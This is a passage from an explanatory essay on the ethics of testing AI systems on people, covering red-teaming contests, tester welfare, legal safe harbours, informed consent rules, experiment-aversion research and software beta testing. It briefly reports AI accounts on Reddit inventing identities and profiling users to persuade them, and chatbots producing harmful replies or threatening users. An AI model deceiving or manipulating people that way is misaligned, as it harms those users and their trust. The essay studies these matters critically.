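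The 2025 Gray Swan contest was bigger, but its organisers did not report how many hours participants spent. If they worked at the same pace as in Anthropic's challenge, about 80 exchanges an hour, the 1.8 million attempts would have taken some 22,000 hours. At expert rates, that time would have cost $2.2 million, while the prizes totalled $171,800.

These figures probably overstate what a company would need to spend, because experts waste less time than a mixed crowd. But the figures leave out staff and computing costs.

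A preview would need a great many early users to find the same universal jailbreak. The average participant in Anthropic's challenge spent about 11 hours on it. Suppose that one early user in 1,000 would try that hard to break the safeguards of a new chatbot, just out of curiosity or malice. The number of early users who would supply the same effort as the 339 participants is:

339 ÷ 0.001 = 339,000

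If the share were one in 100, the number would fall to about 34,000. The share is a guess, and the comparison rests on a single universal jailbreak, when there could easily have been none or several. Even so, the preview compares poorly with the contest. Its attackers would have no automatic grader and little reason to report a success, whereas contestants could earn up to $20,000 for doing so.

The other 338,661 early users would be using an unfinished product. If each received ten replies, and the system failed as often as GPT-5.4 did in real use, they would receive about 125 harmful replies about self-harm in total. Paying experts for all 3,700 hours would cost about $1.10 per early user replaced. That is good value when someone can name the failure in advance, and a company that can afford to launch a chatbot can almost certainly afford it.

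### The Sora protest

Testers who have agreed may still object to the terms. In November 2024, some artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, posted a tool online that let anyone use the generator. In an open letter, they wrote that OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but was really using them for publicity. They called themselves "unpaid R&D" for a company worth $150 billion. They also objected to needing OpenAI's approval before showing anyone what they had made. OpenAI suspended access for all the testers within hours.

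An OpenAI spokesperson answered that hundreds of artists had helped to shape Sora and its safeguards. The spokesperson added, "Participation is voluntary, with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool." OpenAI also pointed out that the artists got free access, and it promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events.

As far as anyone can tell from outside, OpenAI's reply shows that the artists had agreed. They were invited, they knew the product was unfinished, and they could stop. This puts them at the fourth level of agreement, well above almost anyone in a public preview. But the artists were complaining mainly about fairness, and being free to refuse a deal doesn't show that the deal was fair. OpenAI credited them with improving the product, so it had received something of value.

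Free access may be decent payment for a hobbyist who wants to play with a new tool, but it is worth less to a professional who has been asked to find faults and can't freely publish the results. The approval rule seems the more serious problem, because it let OpenAI decide which of the testers' findings the public would see. OpenAI could have fixed both problems cheaply by paying 300 artists $1,000 each, or $300,000 in total, and promising to restrict only dangerous or illegal material.

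The protesters' method also has a weakness, because opening Sora to strangers exposed them to a system whose safeguards were still being tested. Those strangers had agreed to even less than the protesters had.

Similar complaints could arise over contests, where most people also work for nothing. But contestants know the odds are poor and can see the prizes and rules before they begin. Many enjoy competing or want the job interviews. A developer that relies on contests should still publish how many entrants usually win anything, because entrants can't tell from "$171,800 in prizes" that only about one in twelve of them will be paid.

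### Psychological harm to testers

Red teamers spend hours trying to get an AI system to produce abuse, threats and worse, and then have to read what it writes. Ganguli and colleagues were worried about this and consulted people who run content moderation. They let red teamers choose topics they could tolerate. A separate group reviewed the conversations, and the researchers gave them a preview of each one so they could skip it, as well as a group chat where they could talk to each other and to the researchers.

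In an optional survey after ten tasks, reviewers reported low levels of negative feelings and higher levels of positive ones. The attackers also told Ganguli and colleagues that they enjoyed the work. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because anyone who found the material unbearable could have left before the survey, and the survey did not follow people for months afterwards. The models were also text-only and much less capable than today's, so the results may not apply to testers who watch realistic videos of violence.

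Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red teaming carries a psychological risk of its own, because testers have to play a malicious person as well as see the results. They compare the work to that of actors and conflict photographers, whose professions have developed ways to step out of a role or recover from an assignment. Their argument relies on analogy and doesn't show how many red teamers are harmed.

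More direct testimony comes from data labellers. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for an OpenAI contractor, for take-home pay of less than $2 an hour. Some said the work had left lasting mental scars. Testers who attack a model see much the same material, though their task is different.

In interviews in China, Ren and colleagues found that vulnerable red teamers were sometimes marginalised within their companies. They also cite earlier research which found that people from minority groups did most of the work on AI ethics, got little recognition for it and often suffered strain and burnout. A tester in that position may find it hard to tell a manager that the material is too much for them.

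Consent at the start isn't enough, since people can't know how the fiftieth violent conversation will affect them. Testers also need to be able to stop, and the way a developer pays them affects how easy that is. A worker paid only for completed sets loses money by stopping halfway, and a contestant who stops gives up any chance of a prize. An hourly wage that continues through breaks, with the right to switch topics without explaining why, makes it much easier to stop. Testers who handle the worst material should also have access to counselling after the contract ends. If a program can grade a type of failure, nobody needs to read most of the output.

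### Legal protection for outside testers

People who test AI systems without an invitation take a legal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as deliberately bypassing safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. The paper reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the artist spent hundreds of dollars in total starting again.

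Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue anyone who tests a company's systems in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers, and under a section of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. Researchers would have to promptly report what they found, usually keep the details private for up to 90 days, stay away from other people's data and avoid harming users.

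The other promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. A company would either let universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Without this protection, a researcher who is safe from lawsuits could still lose access halfway through a study.

Criminals might call themselves researchers to get this protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people did, not on who they say they are, so someone who sold an exploit or used it on a stranger could not claim it. This is convincing for lawsuits, which happen after the fact, but less convincing for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows what that user intends. Advance approval by a university solves that problem but shuts out people like the lawyer from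 Melbourne unless someone will vouch for them.

When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and Meta offered some protection for good-faith research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. A researcher whose results embarrassed one of these companies would have had to trust that company to judge their good faith fairly. Most existing protection covered only conventional security flaws. OpenAI extended its protection to model safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, and its 2026 bounty gives people an official place to report safety problems.

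A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges, which are a risk when a test could produce illegal images. Governments would have to provide that protection, and progress has been slow. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on generative AI, largely because it thought the companies' terms of service were the real obstacle.

Under those terms, early users who run into a failure by accident can give useful feedback, but they may be breaking the rules if they go looking for the same failure. A developer that opens a preview to learn from failures could give its early users permission to look for them, within stated limits, and promise not to close their accounts for it.

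## Deciding whether a release needs informed consent

Unlike hired experts and contest entrants, early users often don't know they are testing a system. American research rules rarely require a private company to ask for their consent. The moral case for asking is stronger than the legal one, though it doesn't apply to every release.

### What the research codes require

Much of American research ethics goes back to a national commission that Congress created in 1974. The commission's 1979 statement, *The Belmont Report*, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm and seeking the best balance of benefits over harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

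Informed consent follows from respect for persons. The Belmont Report divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a signed form isn't enough if the person couldn't understand it or couldn't refuse. Beneficence separately requires researchers to determine first whether they need human subjects at all. A developer that uses early users to find a failure it could have found by replaying old conversations doesn't meet this requirement, even if those users signed consent forms.

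Justice concerns who is chosen as a test subject. The commission cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after other people could get it. It warned against choosing people because they are easy to reach or manipulate. A company that tests a faulty chatbot in one country and launches the repaired version in another, as Microsoft may have done with its tests in India, should have a better reason than convenience for choosing the test country.

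The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, covers medical research. Under the declaration, the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests, and researchers must tell participants who is funding the study and disclose any conflicts of interest. Most chatbot previews aren't medical research, but the rule about conflicts would suit them well because the company running the test also profits from the launch.

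The binding American rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted it. Before a study begins, an investigator must normally explain its purpose, its procedures, its foreseeable risks and participants' right to leave without penalty, and then obtain their consent. The investigator may not ask them to give up their legal rights. In most cases, an institutional review board must also approve the plan. The board has at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution.

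### Applying the definition to a preview

In guidance for hospitals trying to improve their care, HHS recommends asking four questions in order. The same questions work just as well for a preview release.

1. Is the activity research?
2. Does it involve human subjects?
3. Does an exemption apply?
4. Does the federal government conduct or support the research, or has the institution agreed to follow the rules anyway?

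The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A preview with logs, graders and staff who sort the reports is certainly systematic. It is harder to judge whether the preview is designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which is what distinguishes research from product improvement. According to HHS, a group of hospitals that adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then checks whether errors fall, isn't doing research, but a project that introduces an untested treatment and collects outcomes to establish how well it works may be research. An intention to publish doesn't determine whether a project is research.

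A developer that notices its chatbot giving wrong film times and fixes them is improving a product, but one that measures how often long conversations turn hostile so that it can build a better model is much closer to doing research. OpenAI defends iterative deployment on the grounds that it learns from each system how to make later ones safe, so the knowledge it claims to gain is useful beyond the current product. A company that describes its previews as essential to learning about AI safety can't easily call them routine maintenance when asked about consent. It might reply that the lessons apply only to its own models and so aren't generalizable. That is a somewhat plausible reading of the rule, but it would be odd if keeping the findings secret reduced what the company owed its users.

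The second question is whether the release involves human subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Changing someone's environment for research purposes counts as intervening. A developer could plausibly say it is studying the chatbot and not the user when the chatbot gets a date wrong, but not when it insults the user or leaves them with a false belief, because nobody can tell how much harm those replies did without looking at the person who received them.

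Few exemptions fit a preview. One covers brief, harmless activities such as playing an online game, but only with adults who have agreed in advance. Another covers consumer studies, but only of food in which any additives are at levels regulators have found safe. A third covers existing records if the researchers can't readily identify the people in them and don't try to. That would probably cover a replay of old conversations if removing names and other details makes the users hard to identify.

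The inquiry usually ends at the fourth question. The Common Rule, the main American system for protecting research subjects, doesn't cover a company that runs a preview with its own money, even if the preview looks much like research. It therefore mostly doesn't cover the companies that run the largest tests. A university partner with federal funding could bring a study under the rule, and other laws may apply.

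A developer that decided to follow the rules anyway could ask a review board to waive consent. The conditions for a waiver in the Code of Federal Regulations include minimal risk, no harm to people's rights or welfare, and a study that could not practicably be carried out without the waiver. If the study uses identifiable data, it must also be impracticable without them. Where appropriate, people should get an explanation afterwards. Risk is minimal if the expected harm is no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life. One rude reply about a film would meet that standard, but a chatbot spending fifty exchanges confirming someone's belief in a conspiracy of stalkers would not.

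Practicability would be an even bigger obstacle to waiving consent. WildChat and the waitlist for the new Bing show that many people will opt in, and a preview with a sign-up page already has a place to ask them. A board that took the conditions seriously would therefore have little reason to waive consent for such a preview, though it might well do so for a study of old, anonymised records.

AI researchers are often lax about consent even in work they publish. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to check papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. Only 17.5% of the papers that had collected data from people reported obtaining consent (43.8% at NeurIPS and 2.6% at AAAI). Some of the other researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it, but in psychology it is standard practice to do both.

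### The argument for consent

Whatever the law requires, the moral argument is fairly simple.

1. When a developer admits early users, it knows that the system's safeguards have gaps.
2. It can foresee that these gaps will harm some of the users.
3. It deliberately collects data on what goes wrong.
4. The users don't know these things.
5. Nobody should expose people to foreseeable harm in order to learn from it unless they have agreed.

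If all five are true, the developer should get informed consent before it lets anyone in.

The first premise is nearly always true, but only because every complicated product has faults. It matters more when the developer knows about a particular fault. OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft that Bing might give bizarre answers, so Microsoft could have passed that warning on to the people on its waitlist. A developer can also warn users that there may be failures nobody has imagined yet. The Common Rule similarly requires investigators, where appropriate, to tell people that a procedure may carry risks nobody can currently foresee.

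The second premise depends on the size of the release. At GPT-5.4's rate of harmful replies about self-harm, a preview that produces 1,000 replies will probably include none, but if it produces a million, the developer can be almost certain that somebody will get one. A harmful reply doesn't always hurt the person who reads it, and an average user who receives 100 replies has only about a 1 in 270 chance of getting one. But people who discuss suicide with a chatbot face most of the risk.

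If a company releases a system early just to beat a competitor and studies nothing, the third premise is false and the argument no longer applies. But the company hasn't behaved any better, because it has exposed people to the same failures and missed the chance to learn how to prevent later ones. So collecting data isn't what makes an unsafe release wrong, though it does create a separate reason to ask for consent. McKee points out that many people may not want to support the development of new AI systems at all. They could object to helping with a test even if it carried no risk.

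The fourth premise is true of people who don't know about the test or are covered only by terms of service, and false of people who volunteered after a proper explanation. It is partly true of people who got a general warning about mistakes, as Bing's users did.

The fifth premise is too strong. A shop that moves the bread to see how sales change will annoy a few customers, but it doesn't need their permission. The premise is much more plausible if limited to harms beyond those of daily life, which is roughly the threshold the Common Rule uses. With that change, the argument shows that a developer needs informed consent when it expects a more serious failure, plans to learn from it, and hasn't told the people who may experience it. If a preview's likely failures are wrong film times, an honest notice should be enough.

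### Reasons for not asking

Giving early users something valuable doesn't satisfy respect for persons, which is about who decides whether the benefits exceed the harms. People who joined the Bing preview got a new kind of search engine for free, and many of them enjoyed it. The benefits may have exceeded the harms, which matters for beneficence, but users should still be asked. The Belmont commission thought that volunteers may want to know considerably more about risks than patients, who need the treatment anyway. If the product is as good as the company believes, most people will say yes, so asking them will lose the company few users.

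A better argument against asking for consent is that people behave differently when they know they are being studied. They may avoid private subjects such as relationships, where the potential for harm is especially high, or try to provoke the failure they have just read about. Either behavior could give the developer the wrong failure rate.

The Belmont commission allowed researchers to withhold information only if the study truly required it, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was an adequate plan for telling people afterwards where appropriate. It also warned researchers not to confuse cases in which disclosure would ruin the study with cases in which it "would simply inconvenience the investigator". A developer can tell users that its chatbot may behave badly and that staff are studying how, without describing the exact failure, and this would rarely ruin a preview.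 If some users then avoid mentioning private matters such as a divorce, the developer loses useful data, but only data those users would have objected to supplying.

The most serious objection is that a consent rule could make early users worse off. A company that doesn't want to ask for consent can skip the preview and launch to everybody at once. More people would then experience the same failures, with fewer staff watching. Michelle Meyer, a research ethicist at the American health system Geisinger, defended experiments on similar grounds in the talk *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019). She argued that organisations with captive audiences, such as hospitals, schools and businesses, often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because otherwise they won't know what their policies do.

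This is a good argument for running a preview before a general release, but not for running it silently, because the developer could run the same preview and tell people about it. Silence would be justified only if asking for consent made the preview impossible, and the waitlists suggest that it doesn't. We can avoid rewarding careless launches by expecting at least as much honesty from a company that releases a system with the same gaps to everyone.

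### What people object to in experiments

Meyer's talk drew on research showing that people often accept an untested policy when an organisation imposes it on everyone, but object when the organisation compares two such policies to see which works better. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) call this the A/B effect and report 16 studies of it with 5,873 participants.

In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections. In one version, the director had safety instructions printed on doctors' badges. In another, the director hung them up as posters. In the remaining versions, the director ran an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other. Each participant read one version and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

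The researchers then tried seven topics outside hospitals. The first three columns of figures below give the percentage of people who objected to each decision. The last is the sum of the percentages for the two policies.

| Subject | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
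| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 39.5 |

In every row, more people objected to the experiment than to either policy alone, though for basic income the difference was negligible. None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the four experiments where the researchers sorted people's comments, 18% of those who read about a comparison complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

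Meyer and colleagues find this inconsistent, since in every version somebody imposes an untested policy without asking. They have a point, but people could be consistent either by no longer demanding consent for experiments or by demanding it for untested policies too. For an AI system with known gaps, the second seems better.

Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, give the example of a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to getting one at random, even though nobody minds the randomness itself. The last column of the table fits this explanation quite well, since in six of the seven rows the experiment drew fewer objections than the two policies added together.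 Some people would object to both policies, though, so the sums are somewhat too high, and a small aversion to experiments could remain for retirement plans and poverty.

Dietvorst and colleagues made a more careful version of this comparison. They asked 99 new participants to rate both policies in each pair, to see how closely one person's two ratings agreed. They used the result to pair up the original ratings and estimate how people would have rated the policy they liked less. The estimate averaged 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiments, and the aversion disappeared in all seven topics. Meyer and colleagues objected to calling this a correction, because it combined their data with new data.

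The hospital study and another about blood pressure drugs are harder to explain away. The drugs in the second study were called only A and B, so participants had no reason to prefer either, but they still disliked the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues reply that the descriptions differed in other ways. Only the doctor who ran the experiment seemed unsure how to treat patients, and that doctor might have been breaking the law by running a trial without oversight.

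In *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2018), the same three researchers had already studied how people judge companies' experiments. Their plan, filed in advance, included the question "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" and a scale that began at "It's really bad". Across the paper's six studies, people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they found one policy unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

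Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020; abstract in *Is randomization repugnant?*) ran five further studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment. They found that people can object to an experiment while approving of everything in it. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but mostly did not find the effect in six variations on it. They concluded that the effect doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the variations changed too many things at once to show why the effect had disappeared.

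A developer doesn't need to wait for this disagreement to be settled. Both sides would expect people to object to a test that includes something they would reject on its own, and hardly anyone would approve of giving everybody a chatbot that threatens its users. The disagreement matters more for harmless comparisons, such as two styles of greeting. In any case, these studies measure how people rate short descriptions of things that happened to somebody else. Even if 90% of early users wouldn't mind taking part in a test, their approval can't replace the consent of the other 10%.

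Asking for consent may also reduce the resentment. In a summary of Meyer's talk, Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking whether they would help find out. A company could tell users much the same about an unfinished chatbot.

### The Facebook and Reddit experiments

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. For one group it hid some posts that contained positive words, and for another it hid some that contained negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand.

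The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. These users had agreed only to terms of service and did not know that anyone was adjusting their feeds to see how they would feel. The journal later published an editorial expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

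Facebook's defenders could say that the company was already filtering everyone's feed without knowing how this affected people's moods, and that it ran the experiment to find out. Meyer and colleagues include the case among their examples of the A/B effect. Dietvorst and colleagues think that famous cases like this one drew anger because they included something objectionable in itself. Hiding cheerful posts to see whether people become gloomier does sound objectionable, even if the effect turned out to be tiny.

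A review board might still have waived consent, because the expected harm to most users was small and telling people the purpose in advance could have spoiled the result. But Facebook could easily have put a message in the same news feeds afterwards, explaining the experiment and letting users opt out of future ones. Instead, people learned about it from the press more than two years later and couldn't tell whether they had been part of it. The nearly 700,000 people must have included many with depression, for whom a gloomier feed may have been more than an everyday annoyance.

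The Reddit case is much worse. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. The software generated sixteen possible replies to each post, and another model picked the most promising. For some replies, the software first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience.

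The researchers told the moderators in March, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum's users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning. According to the university, its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but the advice wasn't binding.

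*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments like this with medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Doctors may do that only if no other method would answer the question, and they are expected to document the alternatives that failed. The Zurich team would have had trouble meeting this standard. In a 2024 trial that Jaidka and Ahmed cite, volunteers debated either a person or a language model, and the model changed more minds when it had personal information about its opponent. That trial couldn't show how persuasion works on a live forum, but it answered much of the question with people who had agreed to take part.

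Users of an ordinary preview usually know that they are talking to a machine, they want the product, and the developer hopes that it will behave well. The people in the Reddit experiment, by contrast, had come to argue with other people and got nothing in return for being deceived. They were much like someone who writes to a friend and gets an answer from the friend's AI agent. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what a developer owes bystanders than to what it owes its own users.

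### The 2023 dispute over Bing and ChatGPT

Objections to Microsoft's public preview of Bing were mostly about irreversible harm. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mims that the release was like putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see whether it causes cancer: "After, you can't take it back". Kidd's research suggests that people form lasting opinions soon after they first encounter a subject, so a confident false answer at that point may do lasting damage.

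The comparison is partly unfair, because people have to drink water but chose to join Microsoft's waitlist, and because chatbots, unlike carcinogens, are useful. But Kidd was right that some harms last. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs still held them, so a right to withdraw from a test wouldn't have helped them.

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought the releases were premature and complained that there were no standards for them. He told Mims that new drugs, vehicles and even advertisements have to meet rules before they reach the public, but AI systems didn't. This is less true now, partly because the EU's AI Act includes consent rules for some real-world tests. In the United States, the Common Rule still doesn't cover most company previews.

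Nathan Lambert, whose employer was building a rival to OpenAI's models, partly defended the experiment. Lambert expected a lot of harm from this kind of AI and thought it better for people to know what was coming. Lambert also preferred that Microsoft run the test rather than a startup, because Microsoft would at least fix problems "when the press cycle gets really bad". This prediction was accurate in February 2023, when Microsoft shortened conversations within days of the bad publicity. But relying on bad press is a poor safeguard, because the complaints from India got no press at the time and Microsoft seems to have done nothing about them.

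### When bystanders cannot agree

A developer can't get individual consent from people it doesn't know about. Engineers have long faced this problem. *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger first published in 1983, describes engineering as an experiment on society. Nobody fully knows how a new bridge or chemical plant will behave until people are living with it, and engineers can't get consent from every neighbour. Martin and Schinzinger suggest that engineers publicise what a reasonable person would want to know, and that a group representing the people at risk then consents on their behalf.

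In a footnote, the Belmont commission had declined to set any policy on "social experimentation" and left this question to a later body. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel took it up in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), which proposes sixteen conditions for introducing a technology whose risks nobody can know in advance. Several of them limit the damage. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and the people in charge should contain the risks, increase the scale gradually, watch what happens, and be able and willing to stop. Any harm should be reversible, and if it isn't, they should compensate for it.

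Other conditions take the place of individual consent. The people affected should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and vulnerable people should get extra protection or be left out. These conditions are in some ways stricter than consent, because a company could get a signature from every early user and still not meet them, for example by expanding the preview faster than its staff could read the reports.

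Collective approval is also easier to abuse. A majority can approve a risk that falls mainly on a minority, and a company could choose a friendly panel and call it representative. Collective approval should therefore supplement individual consent, not replace it, wherever the developer can ask people directly. A developer can ask even a million users if they all have to pass through a sign-up page.

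According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, political scientists have run field experiments without individual consent since at least the mid-1920s, when one sent voting information to randomly chosen districts of Chicago. A leaflet about registering to vote carries little risk and people can throw it away, but those reasons wouldn't justify skipping consent for an AI agent that can act on what strangers send it.

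When a subscriber volunteers to test an agent that answers email, the test also affects people who haven't volunteered, such as the subscriber's doctor, sister and landlord. Sen and colleagues note that in medical challenge studies, researchers have to stop an infection from spreading beyond the volunteers and tell the volunteers about that risk. The developer of an email agent could let it write drafts but require the subscriber to send them, which would catch many of the worst mistakes. To inform recipients and give them a way out of the test, the developer could also add a line to each message saying that an AI system on trial helped to write it and that they can ask for a personal reply.

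Collective approval is realistic when an agent is used within one organisation, because a staff council can speak for the people whose messages the agent will read. If the agent is released to the public, no such body represents everyone who might write to its users. A regulator or consumer group could review the plan, but until one does, the developer should limit the agent to tasks where mistakes can be corrected. For example, the agent could schedule meetings, because a meeting set for the wrong time is easy to move, but it should not forward messages, because a medical letter sent to the user's landlord can't be recalled.

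## Judging the comparison with software beta testing

Technology companies also answer the demand for consent by saying that users have always helped to finish software. They argue that no company can find every fault in a complicated program, so letting people try unfinished versions gives everyone a better product. Nobody signs a consent form to try an early version of a web browser, and on this view a chatbot should be no different. Mims described the 2023 chatbot previews as "a sort of invite-only beta test" and noted that technology companies had taken the same approach before.

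People mostly accept software beta tests because the testers chose to join and the worst likely outcome is a crashed program. An AI preview deserves the same acceptance only if its users also chose to join and are unlikely to suffer anything worse.

### How beta testing works

An alpha test comes first and usually stays inside the company, where employees use a version that still lacks features and often crashes. In a closed beta, the company invites a limited number of outsiders. In an open beta, anyone can install the unfinished version. Most accounts trace the terms "alpha" and "beta" to IBM, which used them for hardware before they spread to software. Some testers pay to take part, as they did in 2000 when Apple charged $29.95 for the public beta of Mac OS X.

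The warnings can be frank. Microsoft runs a permanent beta called the Windows Insider Program, whose members choose a "ring" according to how early and unstable a version they want. When Microsoft (2019) released one early version, it warned that the bugs "might be painful for some". It also told members that they would have to reinstall Windows from scratch if they installed the version and later wanted to move to a slower ring, and it explained how to avoid the version. An Insider who read this and went ahead had reached the fourth level of agreement, volunteering after being told.

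The word "beta" is a much weaker warning on its own. Google kept it on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time tens of millions of people relied on it for ordinary email. People can't judge how risky a product is today from a label that stays on for five years.

A staged rollout follows the beta. The company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of its users and compares their crashes and other errors with those of people on the old version. It moves on to 5% or 20% only if the error rates stay below a limit, and otherwise it stops or puts people back on the old version. Microsoft begins each major Windows update with the PCs that it predicts will have the least trouble, and it withholds the update from PCs with known problems until it solves them. It judged the April 2018 update by six areas of PC health and the May 2019 update by 35. Starting with the PCs least likely to have trouble protects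 people, but it also makes the early results look better than the later ones will.

People in the first stage of a rollout generally don't know they are in it. The software industry therefore has two precedents, beta tests that people volunteer for and staged rollouts in which they only accept an update. Companies that compare an AI preview to a beta are appealing to the volunteer model, even if what they do is closer to a staged rollout.

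According to Steve McConnell's programming textbook *Code Complete*, a beta test at fewer than ten sites typically finds 35% of the remaining faults, and one at more than 1,000 sites finds 75%. These figures are rough because the underlying data are decades old, and they give a misspelled menu the same weight as a deleted file.

Software companies don't generally leave it to users to finish the product. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, the consultant Capers Jones (2021) estimates that American companies removed about 85% of defects before delivery in 2011, and that the best projects can remove more than 99%. He says companies can't get past 95% by testing alone. They also need inspections and static analysis, in which people and programs examine the code before anyone runs it. AI developers have no good equivalent, because researchers can so far interpret only a little of what a model's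 parameters do. AI developers therefore depend more than software companies do on watching the system in use, so it matters more who is using it.

### The Windows update that deleted files

On 2 October 2018, Microsoft released a major update to Windows 10, and some people who installed it lost documents and photos. Microsoft paused the rollout after two days. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains the cause and puts the losses at 0.01% of installations.

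Microsoft introduced the fault while responding to user feedback. Windows lets people move standard folders, such as Documents, to another drive. After the previous update, in April, people who had done this complained about an extra, empty copy of the folder, so Microsoft wrote code to remove it. Together with another change, that code deleted the original folder even if it still contained files. If someone had run out of space on drive C and switched to a Documents folder on drive D, but left their older files on C, the update would keep the files on D and delete the older ones.

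Insiders had been reporting lost files for months through Feedback Hub, the app Microsoft gives them for this purpose. Fortune (2018), citing the technology site Engadget, reported that nobody had flagged the problem because it seemed to affect only a few users. Rafael Rivera, who follows Microsoft closely, said in a comment that appears in MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle* that other users had not upvoted the reports and that the software that should have grouped similar reports had failed, "so they got buried in the noise".

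Upvotes are a bad way to find rare faults because the people most likely to upvote a report are those with the same problem. If a fault affects one tester in 10,000, a beta with a million testers contains only about 100 people who can confirm it from experience, while a clumsy new menu could annoy every tester. Microsoft therefore acted on a complaint about empty folders but missed reports that its fix was deleting folders with files in them.

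The staged rollout limited the damage. Only people who clicked "check for updates" could get the new version, so relatively few had it when Microsoft stopped releasing it. But most people who click that button probably want the latest security fixes and don't know that they are among the first to get the update, so clicking it is hardly volunteering for a test.

Within a week of the release, Microsoft had found the cause, offered affected customers free help recovering their files (without guaranteeing success), and added a field to Feedback Hub where users could rate a problem's severity. It gave the repaired version to Insiders first. Microsoft's *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018), published on 13 November, reported no further evidence of data loss. For the next major update, Microsoft lengthened the last stage of testing and had many more of its own employees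 install the update first. It also changed the software that sorts feedback to pick out severe problems even when few users had reported them, according to Petri's *Everything You Need to Know About Windows* (2019).

A columnist in Petri's *How Microsoft Uses Machine Learning to Improve Windows 10 Update Experience* thought quality had fallen since Microsoft dismissed its internal testers in favour of the Insider Program. This is one person's impression, but the deleted files fit it quite well. An employee who lost a folder could have walked over to the people responsible, whereas an Insider could only file a report and hope others would upvote it.

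### Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. As Mims noted, Tesla has long argued that putting it in customers' cars provides the data needed to make it drive as well as a person. AI companies make much the same argument for early release.

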